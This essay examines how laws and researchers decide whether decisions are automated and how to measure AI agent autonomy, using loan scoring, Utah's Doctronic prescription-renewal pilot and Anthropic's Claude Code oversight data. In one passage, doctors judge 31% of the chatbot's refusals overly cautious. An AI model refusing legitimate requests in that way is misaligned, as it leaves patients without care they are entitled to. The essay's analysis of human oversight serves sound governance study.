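The FDA's 2026 guidance on clinical decision support addresses whether software is a medical device, not whether a decision is automated. Software for health professionals can fall outside the legal definition of a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals and patterns, it must work with medical information, and it must support a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The professional must also be able to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they are not meant to rely primarily on the software.

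The scan reader fails because it analyses images, even though a doctor looks at every scan. The dose adviser probably fails the requirement for independent review because it gives no reason for its doses. Showing the doctor the measurements behind a dose would explain little by itself.

The FDA's requirement is about whether a doctor can check the advice, whereas California's definition depends on what the reviewer actually does. A tool with clear explanations could meet the FDA's requirement even if doctors never opened them. A hospital therefore can't use a product's status under the FDA's criteria as evidence that its doctors review the advice.

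### One lender under each test

Two hypothetical loan officers each follow 98% of the score's recommendations. The careful officer spends ten minutes on each application, reads the bank statements and can overrule the score without asking a manager. The hurried officer sees only the score and spends 15 seconds on each. The table assumes that each law otherwise applies to the lender.

| Test | Careful officer | Hurried officer |
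|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 and SCHUFA | Probably not automated, unless the officer still "draws strongly" on the score | Automated, and the agency's score is probably itself the decision |
| EU, AI Act Article 6(3) | No exemption, because the score profiles people | No exemption, for the same reason |
| UK, meaningful human involvement | Probably not solely automated | Solely automated, so the four safeguards apply |
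| California, 2024 draft | Covered if the score is a key factor | Covered |
| California, final rules | Not covered | Covered, because the officer reviews nothing except the score |
| New York City | Not applicable to loans; for job candidates, covered if the score outweighs every other criterion | Not applicable to loans; for job candidates, covered |
| Colorado, 2024 law (repealed) | Probably covered | Covered |
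| Colorado, 2026 law and draft rules | Presumed covered, but the lender may be able to rebut this | Covered |

The 98% figure is the same in both columns, but the answer differs under the GDPR, the UK's law and California's final rules. The most important factor under all three is what the officer reads and can change. To move from the right-hand column to the left, a lender would have to give the officer the full file, enough time to study it and permission to disagree.

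It also matters which recommendations make up the other 2%. Suppose the score recommends refusing 200 of the 1,000 applicants. If all 20 departures were refusals of people the score would have approved, the officer overturned none of the recommended refusals. If the officer instead approved 20 of the 200, the officer overturned one in ten. A regulator could reasonably examine the refusals separately, as the ICO did with rejected job candidates.

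The lender can learn more by hiding the score in another 1,000 randomly chosen cases and giving both officers full files. Suppose the careful officer's decisions match the hidden recommendation in 960 cases and the hurried officer's in 700. Showing the score then raises the match rate by 2 percentage points for the careful officer and 28 for the hurried one. In Colorado, the 2-point increase would help the lender rebut the presumption, but it might not be enough because the score still changed some decisions. In the EU, the 28-point increase would be strong evidence that the lender draws strongly on the score.

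In California, neither result would establish whether the officer provided human involvement, because the three conditions concern the reviewer's knowledge, work and authority. An officer who studied every file thoroughly could provide it even if the score swayed hundreds of decisions, while an experienced officer who glanced at the score and happened to agree with it would not.

The legal outcome also depends on facts unrelated to the officer. If the lender calculated the score itself, there would be no separate agency to hold responsible under SCHUFA. If its system used only fixed rules written by people, the AI Act would not apply. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California's rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million, while Colorado has no such exclusion for small organisations. California's privacy law also exempts some financial data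 that federal privacy law already covers. In Colorado, a notice the lender already sends under federal credit law can be enough if it also contains what the state requires.

### The incentive to add a nominal reviewer

Any law that applies only when nobody is meaningfully involved in a decision gives companies an incentive to add a person. The hurried officer needs about four hours a month to review 1,000 applications, while the careful officer needs about 167 hours. If a regulator accepted the hurried officer's work as meaningful involvement, the lender could use those four hours of labour to avoid having to give notices and offer opt-outs or appeals.

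People who commented on California's revised draft raised this problem. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* summarises their objections and the agency's replies. Some argued that companies could "self-certify" out of the rules by giving a person a superficial role, and that employers had used the same strategy to avoid New York City's law. Others cited automation bias and asked the agency to require that reviewers have sufficient time and resources as well as authority.

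The agency refused to add those words, but its reasons support their case. It replied that a reviewer must analyse the output, which "includes devoting the necessary time and resources", and that a business can't certify itself out of coverage. On this reading, the hurried officer clearly fails the test. But such failures are hard to detect, because an applicant doesn't know how long the officer spent and, as the commenters noted, the public has no access to companies' risk assessments. Enforcing the rule will therefore depend on the agency demanding records such as review times and the files that officers opened.

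Much can depend on how a company describes its own system. In 2024, only 1% of UK businesses that handle digitised personal data reported using automated decision-making, according to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). The ICO observes that many organisations call their systems "decision support" instead, and takes this to mean that many systems keep a person involved. However, the ICO's own study of recruitment suggests that many of these descriptions are wrong.

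The ICO also cites a Bank of England survey in which 55% of financial firms' AI applications involved automated decision-making but only 2% of those uses were fully autonomous. The two figures are consistent only if "automated decision-making" includes systems with some human involvement. A lender could therefore accurately report automated decisions in the survey that are not automated in the legal sense.

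A test based on influence weakens the incentive to add a token human reviewer, because a reviewer who changes nothing doesn't reduce the software's influence. The SCHUFA ruling also weakens it, because a credit agency can't escape its duties by pointing to a loan officer who nearly always accepts the score. The UK has reduced the incentive by making the automated route easier to use lawfully. This works only if the safeguards are effective. An applicant who asks for human intervention gains little if the hurried loan officer provides it.

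### Would broad tests capture ordinary software?

The main argument for narrow tests is that almost every office uses software to help make decisions. Businesses told California's regulator that its definition could cover decades-old tools, such as programs that track safety figures or work out who qualifies for a routine bonus. The technology industry association CCIA (2026) warns that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's and could disrupt routine commercial and employment operations. If every such tool required a notice and an appeal, people would probably stop reading the notices, even those about important decisions such as loans.

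Lawmakers can exclude ordinary tools by type, as Colorado does with calculators, spell-checkers and spreadsheets that require human analysis and don't use machine learning. This gives a business a quick answer, but the same type of tool can be harmless in one use and decisive in another. In an example from California's 2024 draft, a manager who uses a spreadsheet to add up colleagues' evaluations of junior staff is only organising human judgements. But a business that uses one to find what its best managers have in common, and then promotes junior staff who share those traits, is letting the calculation replace human decision-making.

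California's final rules keep this approach by excluding listed tools only if they do not replace human decision-making. One commenter objected that even a decision based solely on a calculator should be exempt. The agency disagreed because businesses could then avoid the rules by choosing a simple tool. The agency's approach is better for decisions about jobs and loans, since a rejection by simple software can be just as final as one by complicated software. Both states limit the law to important decisions, which already excludes most spell-checking and inventory work.

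Fixed rules are a harder case. AFSA (2026), a lenders' association, argues that a documented policy, such as refusing anyone with a recent bankruptcy or a score below a minimum, often determines the outcome. It asked Colorado to accept such rules as evidence against material influence, and Crenshaw reports that the October draft recognises consistently applied cut-offs. Crenshaw wants to go further and exclude tools that apply criteria that people set in advance, because these tools exercise no discretion of their own.

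The argument is reasonable for bankruptcy, a fact about the applicant that the scoring software did not produce. It is much weaker for a minimum credit score. When the lender refuses everyone who scores below 600, people chose the threshold, but the software determines who falls below it. A strict cut-off gives the score more influence over the decision, because the officer can no longer consider anything else.

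Under Crenshaw's proposal, operational independence also doesn't count when nothing is underspecified. In the earlier example of a bank that sends out refusals overnight under one income rule, people specified everything, but nobody looks at any application. Those refusals would probably be solely automated under the GDPR and the UK's test, because writing a rule in advance is not the same as taking part in an individual decision. In Colorado, the bank could point to its fixed cut-off to rebut the presumption, even though the software refused the applicant in the same way.

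## Measuring autonomy when the system also acts

A bank's system that sends out refusals overnight carries out its decisions as well as making them. Medicine has begun to test systems that could do the same. In January 2026 the company Doctronic launched a chatbot in Utah that renews prescriptions, and it plans to let the chatbot do so without a doctor. State and federal laws reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, but Utah can waive its own laws for companies with promising AI products, as Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*

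The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle. The software looks up the latest version of the prescription, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. If it finds that clinical guidelines support a renewal, the order goes to the patient's pharmacy.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets the chatbot renew only 192 listed drugs, for 30, 60 or 90 days at a time. The chatbot can't start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance. Complicated cases go to a doctor, patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor. The agreement reduces doctors' review in three phases.

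| Phase | Patients | When a doctor reviews the AI's decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Before the order goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Afterwards, in every case |
| 3 | All later patients | Afterwards, for 5–10% of renewals each month |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second phase in which Doctronic would check only 10% of cases. Seven months into the partnership, the pilot was still in its first phase. Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

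Moving to phase two requires no change to the software, but it would greatly increase the chatbot's operational independence, because a patient could take the drug before any doctor had seen the case. The prescription might not show the difference. The agreement protects doctors whose only role is to be the "named prescriber", so a doctor's name can appear on a renewal that no doctor has examined. An auditor should therefore compare the time of each doctor's approval with the time the order was sent, rather than rely on the name.

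### What the first results show

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal for 72% of requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They agreed with 69% of its refusals and considered the other 31% overly cautious. If the 69% applies to all its refusals, overall agreement was about 85% (0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69).

Fierce Healthcare also reports a figure of 97%, which counts every renewal that either of two doctors found appropriate. The second doctor reviewed a case only when the first asked for more information instead of approving the renewal, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also reviewed the approved renewals, they might have objected to some of them.

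The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged the AI's decisions from information the AI had gathered. They would probably have disagreed more often if they had interviewed the patients themselves. According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which is the right comparison. The slides also report that an independent evaluation has begun.

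The first phase is also small. Even if none of its 250 patients received an unsafe renewal, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2% of patients. The sampling in phase three could easily miss errors too. If the chatbot issues 1,000 renewals in a month and 10 are unsafe, a random 5% check has about a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% check about 65%. Even when a check includes an unsafe renewal, the patient may already have taken the drug.

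Doctronic's review plan lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate. A second Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, requires doctors to agree with the AI in more than 98% of its first 250 requests, and in more than 99% of the next 1,000, before the review becomes lighter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall below both minimums if Utah counted only the first doctor's opinion.

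The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, arguing in part that patients who keep renewing a drug without an assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. High agreement rates don't address this objection, because a doctor could correctly judge a renewal to be safe without considering whether a different drug would work better.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

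A system that acts leaves a record of what it did, what it had permission to do, when it stopped by itself and when a person interrupted it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses such records from millions of interactions with the company's Claude models. Some came from Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software, where Anthropic could follow whole sessions. Others came from the interface that customers use to connect Claude to their own products, where Anthropic could study only individual uses of a tool (tool calls), such as sending an email.

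In Claude Code, a turn starts when the agent begins to work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The 99.9th percentile is the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds.

| Measure | Lower figure | Higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9th percentile of turn length | Under 25 minutes (late September 2025) | Over 45 minutes (early January 2026) |
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (users with fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (users with about 750 sessions) |
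| Turns that users interrupted | 5% (users with about 10 sessions) | About 9% (more experienced users) |

The first row describes rare events. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed.

The other two rows seem to conflict, since experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often. Anthropic's explanation is that new users tend to approve each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the numbers, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still did not interrupt about 91% of turns.

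Experience may not be the whole cause. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more trusting from the start. Claude Code also asks users to approve every action by default, so some may have changed the setting simply because they found approving each action tedious.

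The agent also limited itself by stopping to ask for clarification, which it did more often than people interrupted it. It stopped to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to seek approval for an action. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions).

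Anthropic argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. That may be true, but the study doesn't compare how many harmful actions each style of supervision prevents. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Software is unusually easy to supervise without approving every action because a programmer can test code before releasing it, whereas a nurse can't test a dose on a patient and then undo it.

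### Why run time misleads

Run time is easy to measure and easy to misinterpret. If an agent works through its actions one after another,

run time = number of actions × average time per action

Suppose an agent carries out 60 actions without approval in 40 minutes. If its developer doubles its speed, it carries out the same actions in 20 minutes, with the same permissions and no closer supervision. Splitting the work among four copies that run at the same time could reduce the original 40 minutes to about 10. Anthropic acknowledges both effects and notes that a fast mode for one of its models generates output 2.5 times as quickly. At that speed, a 45-minute turn spent entirely on generating output would last 18 minutes.

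A change in who uses the agent can also change the figure. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January 2026, while the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. If the number of turns also doubled and none of the new users' turns lasted over 45 minutes, the share of turns above that length would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The 99.9th percentile would then drop even if existing users changed nothing. Anthropic suggests user growth as one possible reason for the decline, along with a shift from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

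Counting the actions between one human input and the next avoids the problem of speed, but the count depends on how the agent does the task. If an agent deletes 500 files one by one, the log will contain 500 actions, but if it writes a short program to delete them all, the log will contain perhaps two. It is therefore better to count consequential results, such as files deleted, payments sent or doses given.

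### A score from 1 to 10

Anthropic had Claude score 998,481 tool calls from its customers' products for autonomy and risk. An autonomy score near 1 means the agent appears to follow explicit human instructions, and a score near 10 means it appears to operate independently. The researchers then averaged the scores within groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
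| Retrieving patients' medical records for users | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Sending meeting reminders automatically | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Checking whether computer systems are working | 8.0 | 1.1 |

The examples show a weakness of the score, which combines underspecification with operational independence. A reminder system might follow exact instructions every morning with nobody watching, whereas a trading agent might be told only to make money. Both score between 7 and 8, but a bank would want to test the trading agent much more thoroughly.

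Anthropic gave Claude no rigid criteria for each score, so the numbers are useful only for comparing actions. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. They could not tell whether the trades involved real money, and they believe many of the riskiest actions were security tests.

The study also estimates that a person was involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, and that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible. The true share is probably lower, since checks on a sample showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, a drop that a developer would hide by reporting only the average.

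These figures describe one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, and nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering. An agent that makes hundreds of small edits also counts far more heavily in the sample than one that makes a single large payment.

### Inspecting the code

Logs exist only after an agent has started to act. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose checking autonomy earlier by reading the code that connects a language model to its tools. They score the code on five attributes, two for impact and three for oversight.

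| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the computer it runs on |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No set end to the interaction |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

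Each attribute also has a middle level. For example, an agent with a few preset tools is in the middle for actions.

Three researchers inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a free software framework for agents, and scored them. Eight could run arbitrary code, and seven reached the highest level for the human in the loop. Inspecting code this way takes few resources and doesn't expose anyone to the agent's mistakes. A hospital could use this method to confirm that a renewal system contains a fixed list of drugs and can't send an order without a doctor's approval.

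The raters agreed reasonably well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters) of 0.64. But kappa was only 0.30 for actions, where disagreement matters most because an agent's available actions determine what harm it can do. Developers can add their own tools or use other frameworks, which makes it hard to find every possible action in the code.

An agent's settings can also give a misleading picture of its autonomy. AutoGen's "always" option makes an agent ask for human input after every step, but the agent may continue after a delay if the developer has also set an automatic reply. An application can also keep one agent in conversation with the user while others do most of the work unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues find it unclear how to rank an agent that needs approval after each mouse click against one that needs it only after trying several searches.

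The method covers the framework but not the model inside it, so replacing the model with a far more capable one could leave every score unchanged. An inspector also cannot tell from the code whether the person who approves an action has the competence, information, time and authority to judge it.

### Measuring how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation measures how much help an agent needs to reach a chosen success rate, information that neither logs nor code contain. The following results are invented for an agent that attempts 100 tasks.

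| Help from the user | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| Approval at important steps | 62 |
| Advice on request | 84 |

An agent's level on Feng and colleagues' scale depends on the required success rate. For example, an agent may complete 50% of tasks alone but need a user's advice to reach 80%. It gets level 5 if the required rate is 50% and level 3 if it is 80%. An evaluator therefore has to publish the required rate with the level. The level also depends on who helps, because an expert's advice might help the agent complete tasks that a beginner's would not.

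The evaluation does not cover how much harm an agent could cause. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that could run all day without supervision but whose only tool is a calculator. It would be highly autonomous but could do very little. An agent that has many powerful tools but keeps asking for feedback could do much more, even though it would be less autonomous.

The result is mainly useful for comparing the help an agent needs with the help it gets. If the agent in the example runs overnight with nobody to advise it, its owner can expect it to fail nearly half of its tasks.

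### Capability and the freedom people grant

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

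A horizon of 27 hours means that the model fails half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours. The model's own working time may differ, and the figure does not measure how long anyone lets it work unsupervised. Given that failure rate, its owner might sensibly grant it much less freedom than the horizon suggests.

Anthropic compares an earlier horizon of nearly five hours for its model Claude Opus 4.5 with a 99.9th percentile turn of about 42 minutes in Claude Code. It warns that the two are not directly comparable, but still takes them as a sign that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. The comparison is weak support for this because the horizon is based on how long a task would take a person, while the turn is how long the model runs, and a model might do five hours of a person's work in 42 minutes. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new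 model, which is better evidence because it suggests that users' trust, their choice of tasks or changes to the product also affected turn length.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Counting only the lines written by AI would therefore greatly overestimate the AI's autonomy. The 88% figure alone does not show whether the models needed that help or engineers chose to stay involved. An assisted evaluation on the same kinds of code changes could help distinguish between these explanations.

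### Five measures to report together

An organisation can cover most of these gaps with five measures. The table gives them for Doctronic's first phase and for an invented month on the ward where the dose adviser controls the infusion pumps.

| Measure | Doctronic, phase one | Dose adviser controlling pumps |
|---|---|---|
| What it may do without approval | Decline a request or refer it to a doctor, but not issue a renewal | Change doses of fluid and vasopressor |
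| Consequential actions without prior approval | No renewals | All 1,000 doses given |
| How often it stopped by itself | Did not recommend renewal in 28% of requests | Never, because it cannot tell when it may be wrong |
| How often a person stopped it | First doctor did not approve 9% of recommended renewals | Nurses stopped 12 further doses |
| Errors in an independent check | Evaluation under way | 3 dangerous doses in a random sample of 100 |

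Test results such as a time horizon belong beside these measures, under a separate heading for capability. Run time is worth including only alongside the number of actions and the system's speed.

The number of doses that nurses stopped is as ambiguous as an override rate, so the hospital has to read it together with the random sample. If 3% of the doses given were dangerous, about 30 dangerous doses reached patients that month. Even if all 12 doses that the nurses stopped were dangerous, the staff caught only 12 of 42, or 29%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the 3% corresponds to catch rates from about 12% to 55%. Even at the top of that range, nearly half of the dangerous doses got through, so the hospital should go back to requiring a doctor's approval before each dose.
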